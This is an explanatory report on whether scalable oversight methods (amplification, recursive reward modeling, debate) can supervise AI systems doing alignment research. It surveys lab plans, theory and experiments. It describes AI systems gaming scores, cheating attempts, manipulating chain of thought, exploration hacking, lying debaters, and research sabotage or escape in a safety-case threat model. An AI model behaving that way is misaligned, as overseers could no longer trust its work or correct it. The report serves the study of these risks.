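# Can scalable oversight supervise AI systems that do alignment research?

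## What is the plan, and how would people check an AI researcher's work?

Scalable oversight is a family of methods that let people, with help from AI, supervise AI work they could not judge well on their own. It belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. Its best-known methods date from 2018, and they are now meant to help people judge whether alignment research done by AI is any good. Several AI laboratories expect AI systems to do much of the research on keeping more capable successors aligned. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues call this a leading proposal for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.

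Ordinary training already depends on human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was used to train ChatGPT, people rate a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those ratings, and the first model is trained to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. This works as long as the raters can recognise good work. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, said in a 2023 podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that RLHF will not scale because it assumes that humans understand in detail what the system is doing. A laboratory running AI systems equivalent to millions of researchers could not review all of their output, and its raters would miss important bugs in what they did review.

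Rater errors do more than add noise to the grades, because training favours whatever scores well. If raters reliably mistake one kind of bad work for good, the model learns to produce that kind. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a case from Atari games in which an agent trained against a frozen reward model earned higher and higher predicted scores while its real score in the game collapsed. The failure was visible because the game has its own score, which many tasks lack. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives economic policy and scientific research as examples of work "beyond human scale", where a person can neither demonstrate the right behaviour nor grade it.

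An AI researcher might hand in a report claiming that a new training method removes deception from the next model and will still work on models much larger than any tested so far. The report might come with tens of thousands of lines of code and millions of lines of test transcripts. If raters reward reports for being persuasive, enough training will make the reports very persuasive, whether or not they are correct.

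### OpenAI's superalignment plan

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence within four years. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the team would build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", then run it with vast amounts of computing power to align more capable systems step by step. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, led the team with Leike. The company pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over the four years.

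The plan had three steps for aligning that first automated researcher:

1. Develop a training method for tasks that people find hard to evaluate. Scalable oversight would supply feedback where people with AI help could still judge, and research on generalization would study how models carry that feedback over to tasks nobody can supervise.
2. Validate the result, by automating the search for bad behaviour and for suspicious structures inside the model.
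3. Stress-test the whole pipeline by deliberately training misaligned models and confirming that the checks catch them.

The stress test has an advantage over the rest of the plan because the researchers planted the flaw and therefore know the right answer. OpenAI also set a demanding standard in a footnote, which says that a solution would have to include evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community.

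On the AXRP podcast, Leike said he expected AI to take over types of tasks rather than whole jobs. AI would run experiments early on, but choosing which experiments would advance alignment would be much harder to automate. The large gains would come late, once AI does 99% or 99.9% of the tasks and each remaining hour of human work yields a hundred or a thousand times as much research. He expected the first automated researcher to align a better version of itself, which would then align the next, rather than start with superintelligence.

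Daniel Filan, the interviewer, objected that a system that can plan, invent and reason expertly about misalignment may already be the dangerous thing one wanted help with. Leike called this an empirical question and said developers can measure how well a model deceives people, or copies itself out of the company's servers, and compare that with how much it helps. He added that small, well-scoped tasks, such as suggesting the next experiment after a paper, need no long-run goals. Filan doubted that anyone could choose a next experiment without the overall aim in mind. Leike replied that the aim could go into the instructions, and that a person could reward each suggestion on the spot instead of waiting years for the outcome. That may well avoid training long-run goals into the system, but it still depends on the person's ability to recognise a good suggestion.

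The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned the remaining staff, about 25 people. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported from half a dozen anonymous sources that the team never received anything close to the promised compute and that executives routinely turned down its requests for more. One source said the team never learned how the company meant to count the 20%, which could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or almost nothing until the fourth year. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. These events bear on whether a company will set aside chips for checking when its products need the same chips, but they did not test the technical idea.

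Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked with the team, argued for the plan in 2024 in *IIIc. Superalignment*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He thought people probably cannot align vast superintelligence directly, but that a mix of methods has a reasonable chance of aligning systems somewhat smarter than people, and that millions of copies of those systems can do the research for the next step. He expected scalable oversight to help with work that is merely too long to check, such as a million lines of code. He was less hopeful about work beyond human concepts, as quantum physics would be for someone who knew only Newtonian physics. The pace frightened him most, because AI might go from human-level to vastly superhuman in less than a year.

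### Three ways to help the judge

In **iterated amplification**, a person gets a question that is too hard to answer alone and several copies of the current model to help. The person asks a subquestion, a copy answers it, and after a fixed number of such rounds the person writes an answer to the original question. Because human time is scarce, a second model learns from these transcripts to ask subquestions and combine the answers as the person does, and it then generates many combined answers. The main model trains on these answers until it can give the combined answer directly. The cycle repeats with the improved model as the helper.

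At first the model answers at random, so the person in effect works alone. The model then learns to answer easy questions, which lets the person handle slightly harder ones, and the process repeats. Christiano and colleagues write that, if all goes well, the final model approximates an exponentially large team of copies of the person. What counts as a good answer depends entirely on how the person splits questions and weighs the replies, with no outside score to define it.

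The person checking the deception report might ask the helpers whether the tests put the model in situations where lying was to its advantage, whether the model can tell a test from real use, and whether the effect shrank between the smallest model and the largest. The second question is itself a research question, and the helpers can answer it only if earlier rounds trained them on similar questions. The person combines the answers into a verdict, which becomes training data. The verdict could also serve as the reward for the AI researcher that wrote the report, a use Christiano and colleagues expected to matter in many real applications.

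The plan works only if a question can be split into pieces that helpers can answer separately. Christiano and colleagues tried the training loop on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, with a hand-written program standing in for the person. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on the true answers. It also needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while direct training needed tens of millions of solved ones. So the loop can be stable and need relatively little supervision. But Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that their experiments did not test whether people can split a messy scientific claim in this way.

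**Recursive reward modeling** extends RLHF by having AI agents help the user rate other agents' work. The user first trains an agent on a task simple enough to rate without help. That agent then helps the user rate a more capable agent on a harder task. A reward model learns from these assisted ratings, reinforcement learning trains the new agent against the reward model, and the process can repeat. Leike and colleagues give an example close to AI alignment research, in which one agent runs experiments and writes a research paper, and another reviews whether the experiments were sound and whether the text reflects the results.

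For the deception report, one assistant could rerun the experiments, another could search the transcripts for lies that the AI researcher's own tests missed, and a third could check the claim about larger models against the measured trend. Developers might train the assistant that searches transcripts on small cases in which they already know which statements are lies. The user reads the assistants' findings and scores the report. The AI researcher is trained on these scores, so it learns to write reports that pass this particular panel's checks.

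Leike and colleagues require the evaluation to cover every aspect that matters, because the new agent may push a neglected aspect in any direction. If no assistant checks whether a deception benchmark measures lying or only a certain way of phrasing things, training will favour methods that fix the phrasing. The assistants also do a larger share of the evaluation with each round, so the user has to trust them more. Leike and colleagues leave open whether small errors by early assistants grow or shrink in later rounds. Their scheme also assumes that evaluating research is easier than producing it.

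In **debate**, an opposing AI helps a human judge evaluate an answer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out a zero-sum game in which two agents see the same question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The agents train by playing against themselves, as the programs that mastered Go did. A reward model can learn to predict the judge's verdicts, so people need to decide only some of the games. After training, the model can answer without a debate because it has learned which answers hold up against an opponent's objections.

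Suppose one debater defends the deception report. The opponent objects that every test prompt had the same format, so the model may have learned to be honest only in that format. The defender cites an audit that used free-form conversations. The opponent produces eleven conversations from that audit in which the model lied and the automatic grader missed it. The judge can check this claim by reading the eleven conversations, even though they could never have evaluated the whole report.

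The method is attractive because the judge has to see only one path through the enormous tree of points and counterpoints that makes up the full case for or against the report. Two opponents choose that path, and each has every reason to pick their best line. The path is good evidence about the tree only if "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which is the central claim of Irving and colleagues. They treat whether this holds in any real setting as an empirical question, although optimal play in an idealised version of the game provably yields right answers to a very large class of questions.

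The report's claim about larger models is hard to check with any of the three methods. Irving and colleagues remark that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin came up heads if the coin is never shown. Similarly, nobody can show the judge how a much larger model behaves, because that behaviour hasn't happened yet. Helpers, assistants and debaters can bring evidence about the trend so far, but the judge still ends up with a forecast, though perhaps a very well-argued one.

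### What the laboratories rely on in 2026

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes a study in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on training a strong model with labels from a much weaker one, a stand-in for people supervising smarter machines. The score was the performance gap recovered, the share of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best possible performance that the training closes. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The Claude copies reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

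Their best method carried over well to mathematics (0.94) and less well to code (0.47). When Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it produced no statistically significant improvement. Some copies also gamed the scoring. One skipped the teacher and told the strong model to choose the most common answer to a mathematics problem, because that answer was usually correct. Anthropic caught and disqualified such entries, and concluded that the bottleneck in alignment research could shift from having ideas to evaluating them.

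A real counterpart of the deception report appeared in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set teams of five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. They defined deception narrowly, as stating under pressure something the model privately knows to be false, and scored it on public benchmarks. On average across runs, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. The best method also helped on a model 4.5 times larger. Six experienced human researchers averaged 20%, but they had at most eight hours and no chance to revise. By Anthropic's count, Claude's best method beat the best human proposal by 20%, a much smaller margin than the one between the averages.

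Benchmarks, including one that the agents never saw, did most of the checking, and nobody used debate or amplification. A monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, read each method's code before it ran. A search through about 1,600 transcripts found attempts to cheat in 39. Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because a benchmark, rather than a fallible person, can decide whether a fix works. The study is therefore good evidence that AI can do alignment research where something like an answer key exists. Its evidence on scale is encouraging but thin, because the deception result covers one step up from a very small model and Anthropic did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training. A separate trial came closer to the superalignment plan. In it, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of that model's safety gap within 60 hours, compared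 with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

Google DeepMind calls scalable oversight "amplified oversight". Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists an amplified oversight team at DeepMind and an engineering team for automated alignment research, so the company had people working on both the assisted judge and the AI researcher. The review gives a 2025 paper by Rohin Shah and colleagues, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, as DeepMind's public alignment agenda. It found no public agenda for OpenAI and no named successor to the superalignment team.

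OpenAI restated its aims in two documents published on the same day in September 2026. In *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), described the company's top priority as an automated AI researcher that would work with people on alignment. *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that OpenAI already had an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and was aiming for the full researcher by March 2028. People at OpenAI still decide which ideas and results to pursue. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully involved at least one human intervention.

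OpenAI's main method of checking is to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The company tries not to train on that text, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything in it. Pachocki reported that this method is getting less reliable because newer models can do more without written reasoning and are better at manipulating the reasoning they do write. The essay never mentions debate, amplification or recursive reward modeling. It says that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, and Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common.

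Geoffrey Irving, the first author of the debate paper and a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, described the laboratories' approach in an August 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. He said they use character training, which is meant to make a model generally good, along with some version of scalable oversight and a great deal of monitoring. He described the oversight part as models supervising themselves as they get stronger, whereas the 2018 proposals all started from a person's judgement.

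Irving thinks the mixture could work but sees no strong argument that it will. He thinks that none of the oversight methods in use definitely works at scale, and that all of the laboratories' evidence comes from systems short of superintelligence. He also trusts generalization less than many people at the laboratories do, partly because of Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from around 2022. Its developers trained it to answer factual questions without saying anything racist, but when they later trained it on poetry as well, it readily wrote racist poems. Tom Reed, the interviewer, suggested that far more capable models would not make such a mistake. Irving conceded that better models may generalize better, but said the field should not rely on this as much as it does.

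## Would honest arguments beat misleading ones in principle?

Debate works only if a lie is harder to defend than to refute. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proved that honest play wins in an idealised version of debate, and that a judge with modest abilities can then settle questions far too large to check directly. Their proof assumes perfect debaters. Most of the theory since then is about what a dishonest debater can get away with when neither side is perfect.

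### The 2018 theorem

Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, disagree about how many prime numbers lie below a very large number. The judge can add, and can test whether a single number is prime, but can't count through the whole range. Alice states a total for the range and a total for its lower half, which together imply a total for the upper half. If her overall total is wrong, her total for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob picks a half where it is. Alice then splits that half, Bob picks again, and so on until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. Each round halves the range, so 300 rounds are enough for a range containing more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe. Alice can't win with a false total against a Bob who always picks correctly, so she does best by telling the truth.

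The general result uses complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time and memory it takes to solve them. A polynomial-time judge is one whose work grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. If a single adviser gives this judge evidence to check, the judge can decide the problems in the class NP, where every correct "yes" has a short proof. In a debate, the answer is yes exactly when Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on, until the judge H accepts:

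∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

Here q is the question and the x's are the debaters' statements. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of q, such formulas can express every problem in PSPACE, the problems an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. Irving and colleagues showed that for any problem in PSPACE, some polynomial-time judge makes optimal play give the right answer. PSPACE contains NP, and complexity theorists believe it is much larger. PSPACE also includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves.

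The theorem assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, which Bob needs because he can't spot the false half without counting it. It also assumes the judge gets the last small question right. A mathematician can choose a judge to suit the problem, whereas a laboratory has to use people. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and didn't expect trained models to solve everything in PSPACE. They thought that above some threshold of judging ability, only the strength of the debaters would limit debate, but they didn't know whether people are above it.

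### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Beth Barnes, whom Irving hired at OpenAI, tested debate with people there, and Irving described the results to 80,000 Hours. Her debaters argued about physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the answers. When Barnes found a dishonest way to win, she changed the rules to block it and ran more debates. This worked until debaters began to win with long, complicated arguments that sounded right but contained a mistake nobody could find, including the person making the argument. The honest debater could only say that there must be a flaw somewhere, and the dishonest one could answer that an opponent who knew of a flaw would point to it.

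Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of which is false, and every step looks equally plausible to both debaters. An opponent who challenges one step at random would hit the false one in 1 of every 1,000 debates. Even 100 challenges would expose it only 10% of the time. With one challenge per debate, training would reward the dishonest debater 999 times out of 1,000. The judge can't reject every argument of this kind, because a sound argument of 1,000 steps would look the same.

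*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical example. A dishonest debater claims that a huge number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes that neither debater knows. Both debaters can use a fast test to see that the claim is false, but nobody knows a fast way to find the factors on an ordinary computer. The dishonest debater divides all the smaller numbers into intervals and claims, for each interval, that it contains no factor. The opponent knows that one of these claims must be false, but would have to factor the number to say which. The 2018 theorem avoids the problem only because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who could factor the number.

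Irving thinks obfuscated arguments threaten every scalable oversight method, including amplification and constitutional AI, in which a model gives the training feedback by following written principles. All of these methods rely on models to give the reasons for and against an answer. A model with finite abilities can give only some of the reasons, and it may be much better at finding evidence for a false claim than evidence against it. In amplification, a person could give each of the 1,000 steps to a different helper, and every helper might report that its step looks fine. Irving thinks this failure is fairly likely, though not certain, once models are beyond what people can reliably supervise. Experiments on today's models can't determine whether it will happen, because by his account the models' reasoning breaks down after a few turns of adversarial argument.

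### Two repairs and what they require

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a game that an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computing, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In the simplest version, Alice writes out every step of her argument, Bob names a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater's work grows only slightly faster than the number of steps, and the number of questions a person has to answer stays constant however long the argument gets.

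This removes the hidden flaw because Alice has to spell out each step until a person could check it. Bob can then go through all 1,000 steps, predict what a person would say about each, and find the false one. In the two-primes example, Alice would have to write out a separate division for every possible factor, and she would never finish.

People often disagree about a single step, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also allow for judgements that vary from person to person. Their example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study as clearly flawed and estimates that three-quarters of raters would agree with her. If Bob objects, raters look at that study, and Alice wins if roughly three-quarters of them agree. The method saves human effort only if small errors in these estimates have a limited effect on the final answer. If errors can grow by a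 factor of K before the conclusion, the number of human judgements needed grows with K², and in the worst case K is as large as the number of steps.

All this requires the AI to write out a complete argument that people could check. For a large change to a computer program, the AI would have to write documentation thorough enough to answer every plausible criticism in advance. It may not be possible to write out such an argument for a researcher's hunch that one experiment is more promising than another.

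Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 proposal, goes back to following a single line of argument. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each subclaim and doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They break that subclaim down in the same way until they reach one small enough for a person to judge. Alice's reward is proportional to Bob's error, and she gains only if she named its direction correctly.

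Bob can say that each step of the 1,000-step argument has a 99.9% chance of being right and that the argument as a whole is almost certainly wrong. These statements are consistent because he believes that exactly one step is false but doesn't know which. Alice doesn't know either. Whichever step she picks is probably true, so Bob's figure is off by only 0.1 percentage points and she gains almost nothing by lying. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, without using vastly more computing power than Alice, Bob can always find probabilities that she can't, on average, tell from the truth.

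An honest Alice has a harder time, because Bob can be sceptical of everything. She must know the answer to every subclaim in her breakdown, and the breakdown must be stable. A breakdown is ρ-stable if changing each subanswer with probability at most δ changes the conclusion with probability at most ρδ. For example, if two-thirds of published studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, which gives ρ = 4.

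A chain of 1,000 steps that must all hold is much less favourable. Halving it repeatedly takes ten rounds with ρ = 2 in each, and the formula then guarantees an honest Alice a reward of only 1/2¹¹, about 1/2,000. Bob has to keep his errors below that, and his effort grows with the square of the precision, so the saving over checking every step disappears. Guaranteeing that Alice answers correctly 95% of the time would require each condition to hold on all but about five questions in a million.

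If Alice has no stable breakdown, she loses even when she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as the safe way to fail, but it could make the method useless for many research questions. Their main theorem also originally had an error in its definition of stability, which three of the coauthors found and fixed in a July 2026 revision. In August 2026, Irving still said the field has no good solution to obfuscated arguments.

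### Biased judges and imperfect training

Random mistakes by judges average out over many debates, but systematic ones don't. In 2018, Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate can still work when judges are consistently wrong about some questions.

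Training may also fail to find the honest strategy, even if it is the best one. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest and lose the ability to expose lies, so one of them can start winning by lying again. Training against a weak opponent can also cause problems. Irving told 80,000 Hours that a Go program trained only to beat an opponent of fixed strength learns bad habits and then loses badly to a strong player.

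A model could interfere with its own training through **exploration hacking**, in which a debater avoids trying certain strong arguments so that training never reinforces them. Both debaters may then settle into a stable pattern that only looks like the best possible play.

### A safety case built on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), written at the UK AI Security Institute, sets out what else would have to be true before a company could rely on the method. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one concerns a slightly superhuman agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking data. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, and it spends perhaps 12 hours on work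 that would take a person one or two weeks. It returns a paper, and the developers reset the data centre.

The argument assumes that the trained agent plays the debate game close to optimally. To support this, developers would need a proof that strong, computationally feasible strategies exist, signs that further training brings little improvement, and evidence against exploration hacking. Nobody yet knows how to get robust evidence against exploration hacking. One idea is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's score hardly falls, it probably wasn't deliberately underperforming.

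Good play must then lead to correct answers, apart from a small fraction of errors. Nobody can check the agent's answers directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary process that follows every argument and counterargument to its end and asks a human judge about each. Debate has to give nearly the same answers as this exhaustive process, but obfuscated arguments could prevent this. The exhaustive process also has to find the truth, and it won't if the judges are biased. A debater might also use a word in different senses in different subclaims, and a judge who sees only one subclaim would miss this. Some truths may have no step-by-step argument because people know them only from long experience. Buhl and colleagues think this is especially plausible for research taste, the sense of which projects are worth doing.

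The error rate must also stay low after the agent is deployed. To keep it low, developers would continue holding debates about its answers and actions and retraining it on the results.

The last premise is that a low error rate is good enough, which holds only where a few bad actions can't do serious damage. If one in 1,000 actions is bad, an agent that takes 1,000 actions in a session will average one bad action, far too few for sabotage that needs 20. Resetting the data centre should stop errors from adding up across sessions. But the agent might mislead people with statements that are each true, or its copies might coordinate without communicating because they are the same model.

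Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. The largest gap is probably the lack of a test for exploration hacking, because without one developers can't tell whether the agent is playing as well as it can. Buhl and colleagues also expect good human judgement to be among the hardest parts to secure.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more broadly. In established safety engineering, a safety case guides efforts to reduce hazards throughout a system's life, while alignment researchers have tended to present theirs as justifications after development. This criticism seems only partly fair to the debate sketch, which starts with the training method and continues into use. But the sketch works through only research sabotage in detail, and leaves malicious code and the agent's escape from the data centre to be covered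 by similar arguments.

Irving's new nonprofit, Resolution, is working on several of these gaps. Its founders come from the AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a group that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. They want 40 to 80 staff within two years and initial funding of $100–150 million. One of their main goals is an **asymptotic guarantee**, a proof that a training method makes unsafe behaviour tolerably rare if it gets enough training time and data. They plan to prove this under simplifying assumptions about training, not for real neural networks, and then to bring real training as close to those assumptions as they can.

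In this programme, complexity theory would identify games in which honesty is the best strategy, and learning theory would study whether training can reach it. Resolution's founders consider debate useless if practical training can't reach the safe equilibria. They plan to have AI systems do much of the research, partly because trying to prove an idea is a good way to filter out false progress. They are not confident that this automation will work in time, even if the AI systems aren't scheming, and they say all of their lines of research could fail.

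### How far the methods have to reach

In reply to worries about superintelligent debaters, Leike argues that under the superalignment plan, oversight has to work only up to roughly human-level automated researchers. Buhl and colleagues rely on a similar limit when they assume an agent that is only slightly superhuman. This makes the task easier but doesn't get rid of obfuscated arguments, which appeared in Barnes's debates between people. Somebody also still has to judge the first automated researcher's proposals for aligning the next one.

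Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a long-standing critic of such plans, objected to amplification in 2018, arguing that a system built from aligned parts may not be aligned. A thousand well-meaning people could each carry out one simple instruction and together run a dangerous program that none of them understands. Christiano answered that the helpers should do more than follow instructions. Each would try to help the person and keep that person informed and in control, and he hoped that a system built from such helpers would have the same aim and would correct small departures from it. This may be true, but it is an assumption about how people and models divide up work, and the complexity theorems don't establish it.

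Yudkowsky and Irving debated scalable oversight for 90 minutes at a conference in August 2026. *Transcript*, posted by the LessWrong user gustaf (2026), records that Yudkowsky began by saying he expects aligning superintelligence to be beyond the reach of current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement. Whether the theory's unproved conditions look like a research agenda or a reason to stop depends on whether the reader thinks the problem is within reach.

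Christiano moved away from amplification some years ago. In 2021 he founded the Alignment Research Center, and that December he, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu published *Eliciting latent knowledge*, about getting a model to report what it knows even when no person can check the report. Their example is an AI that guards a diamond. A thief could replace the diamond and fool the camera, so that the AI knows about the theft but a person watching sees nothing wrong. If developers train the AI to answer questions about the diamond, it may learn to say either what it knows or what a person watching the camera would believe. Both kinds of answer would be scored as correct on every question that people can check. A solution would help where debate is weakest, because the model would not have to turn its knowledge into an argument that a judge can follow.

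Nobody has found a general solution to that problem either. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) summarises a November 2026 interview with Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board but spoke as a private citizen. Christiano expects the next few generations of models to benefit from better graders and from fixes for reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing the intended task. He thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and he hopes AI systems will work out the solution themselves as AI progress accelerates.

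## Have these methods helped people and weaker models judge correctly in experiments?

Most early tests of debate used QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Judges can't answer from general knowledge because the stories are fiction, and researchers know the right answers because readers with unlimited time agreed on them. To imitate a capable AI that knows things its supervisor doesn't, researchers give the debaters the story and let the judge see it only briefly or not at all.

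### Debates about stories

The first results were negative. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 194 crowdworkers had 90 seconds with a story to choose between two answers to a question about it. In some trials they also saw short passages that hired writers had chosen to support each answer. In others they saw the passages and a written argument for each answer. The passages improved accuracy, but adding the arguments did not. On questions whose wrong answer had fooled hurried readers and was also the one careful readers judged the best decoy, accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with passages, and 71.7% with passages and arguments.

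The writers had not answered each other's arguments, which might explain the result. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) therefore added a round of counter-arguments. It also used 16 judges who had done well in a pilot and allowed them up to five minutes per decision. The judges chose correctly 74.8% of the time with the story and passages, 72.8% when they also read arguments, and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. None of these differences was statistically significant.

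The next two studies hid the whole story from the judge, but debaters could show short quotations, which software checked against the text. They also replaced the earlier comparison with **consultancy**, in which a single expert argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time and the judge asks questions. Consultancy imitates a bad case of RLHF, in which raters can't tell a true answer from a convincing false one.

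Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited 19 people at New York University, most of them from its debate team, as debaters and judges. They also tried GPT-4 as a debater. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used only large language models (LLMs) as debaters. Their main debater, GPT-4 Turbo, wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model picked the most persuasive one.

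| Study | Debaters | Judges | Debate | Consultancy | No help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% | Not tested |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% | Not tested |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Models | 76% | 54% | 48% |

People who judged the GPT-4 Turbo debates did almost as well as people who had read the story, and those readers get at least 89% of such questions right. The gain with human debaters is less certain, because it only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04) and because Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy partway through the project, when the group of participants had changed.

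GPT-4 probably failed to help in 2023 because it was both a poor debater and a poor liar. In debates, it quoted about a third as much new text per round as human debaters did, and it kept repeating quotations. As a dishonest consultant, it fooled the judge only 13% of the time, compared with 40% for dishonest human consultants. Its consultancy score was high mainly because it lied badly, so that score is not evidence that consultancy would work with better liars.

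### Whether the judge can see the evidence

In the two negative studies, judges could search the story themselves, and the comparison group in the second study already had the best passages, so arguments could help only by adding to what they had. In the two positive studies, judges saw only what the debaters chose to reveal. Consultancy is also easy to beat, because the consultant is assigned to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

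Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind varied both conditions in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). They ran nine tasks with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and four models as judges. Debate beat consultancy across the tasks. When the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, debate also beat answering without help for every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. But all the judges did better still when they read the article themselves.

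Debate helped judges much less when they could see the whole problem, such as a mathematics or logic question. GPT-3.5 judged slightly better with debate than when it answered directly, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference. Gemma 7B did worse with debate, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself.

Kenton and colleagues also note that judges in the earlier study by Khan and colleagues did better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. This matches the first negative study, where passages helped and arguments didn't. Much of the benefit of these debates may come from someone finding the relevant evidence.

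The opponent seems to matter too. Judges were more accurate in human debates than in human consultancies, even though the debates revealed less of the story (3.5% on average, compared with 5.8%). Michael and colleagues think a judge can give more weight to a claim if a well-informed opponent has had the chance to refute it and hasn't.

Alignment research would need both kinds of help. A judge who can't read millions of lines of test transcripts is much like a judge without the story, and debaters can point to the few conversations that matter. Deciding whether those conversations undermine the conclusion is more like a logic problem in which the judge already has all the information, and here the 2024 evidence for debate is weak. The theory of debate assumes that the judge gets the last small step right. But when Kenton and colleagues read 12 logic debates in which their strongest judge chose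 wrongly, they found that the judge had made a logical error in 11 of them, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw.

An experiment that let the consultant choose which answer to defend had more encouraging results. When the consultant argued alone, judges were about as likely to agree with it when it was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued against it, judges rejected wrong answers much more often, though they also rejected more right ones.

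### Persuasive debaters and true answers

A laboratory that trains debaters to win wants the training to make the truth win more often. Khan and colleagues tested whether it does by creating 20 debaters of different strengths from four models. Some chose the most persuasive of several drafts, and some revised their arguments after criticism. The debaters competed in a tournament and were rated with Elo, the system chess uses to estimate skill from wins and losses. The ratings depended only on which debater the judge believed, so calculating them didn't require knowing the correct answers.

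When two copies of a highly rated debater argued, the judge was more likely to find the right answer. Extra persuasiveness helped the debater with the true answer more than the one with the false answer. But the judge became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues found a weaker version of the debate result, mostly on tasks where the judge couldn't see the article.

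*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports an experiment that trained the debaters instead of only selecting their best drafts. After a debate, judges were right on 82.5% of easy questions and 65.7% of hard ones. After hearing one consultant, they were right on 73.5% and 56.7%. With two consultants, they were right on 82.2% and 62.0%, so most of the improvement over one consultant did not require a debate.

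These results don't show what happens with debaters much stronger than GPT-4 Turbo. When human judges went wrong in the debates run by Khan and colleagues, it was usually because the honest debater made a weak case, often with badly chosen quotations. More skill fixes that kind of mistake, but once the honest debater makes few of them, further skill might mostly help the liar, for example by letting it make arguments whose flaws nobody can find, as happened in Barnes's physics debates. Such arguments are harder to make about a short story when quotations are checked. The models had also been trained to favour honesty, which may have made them worse at defending false answers.

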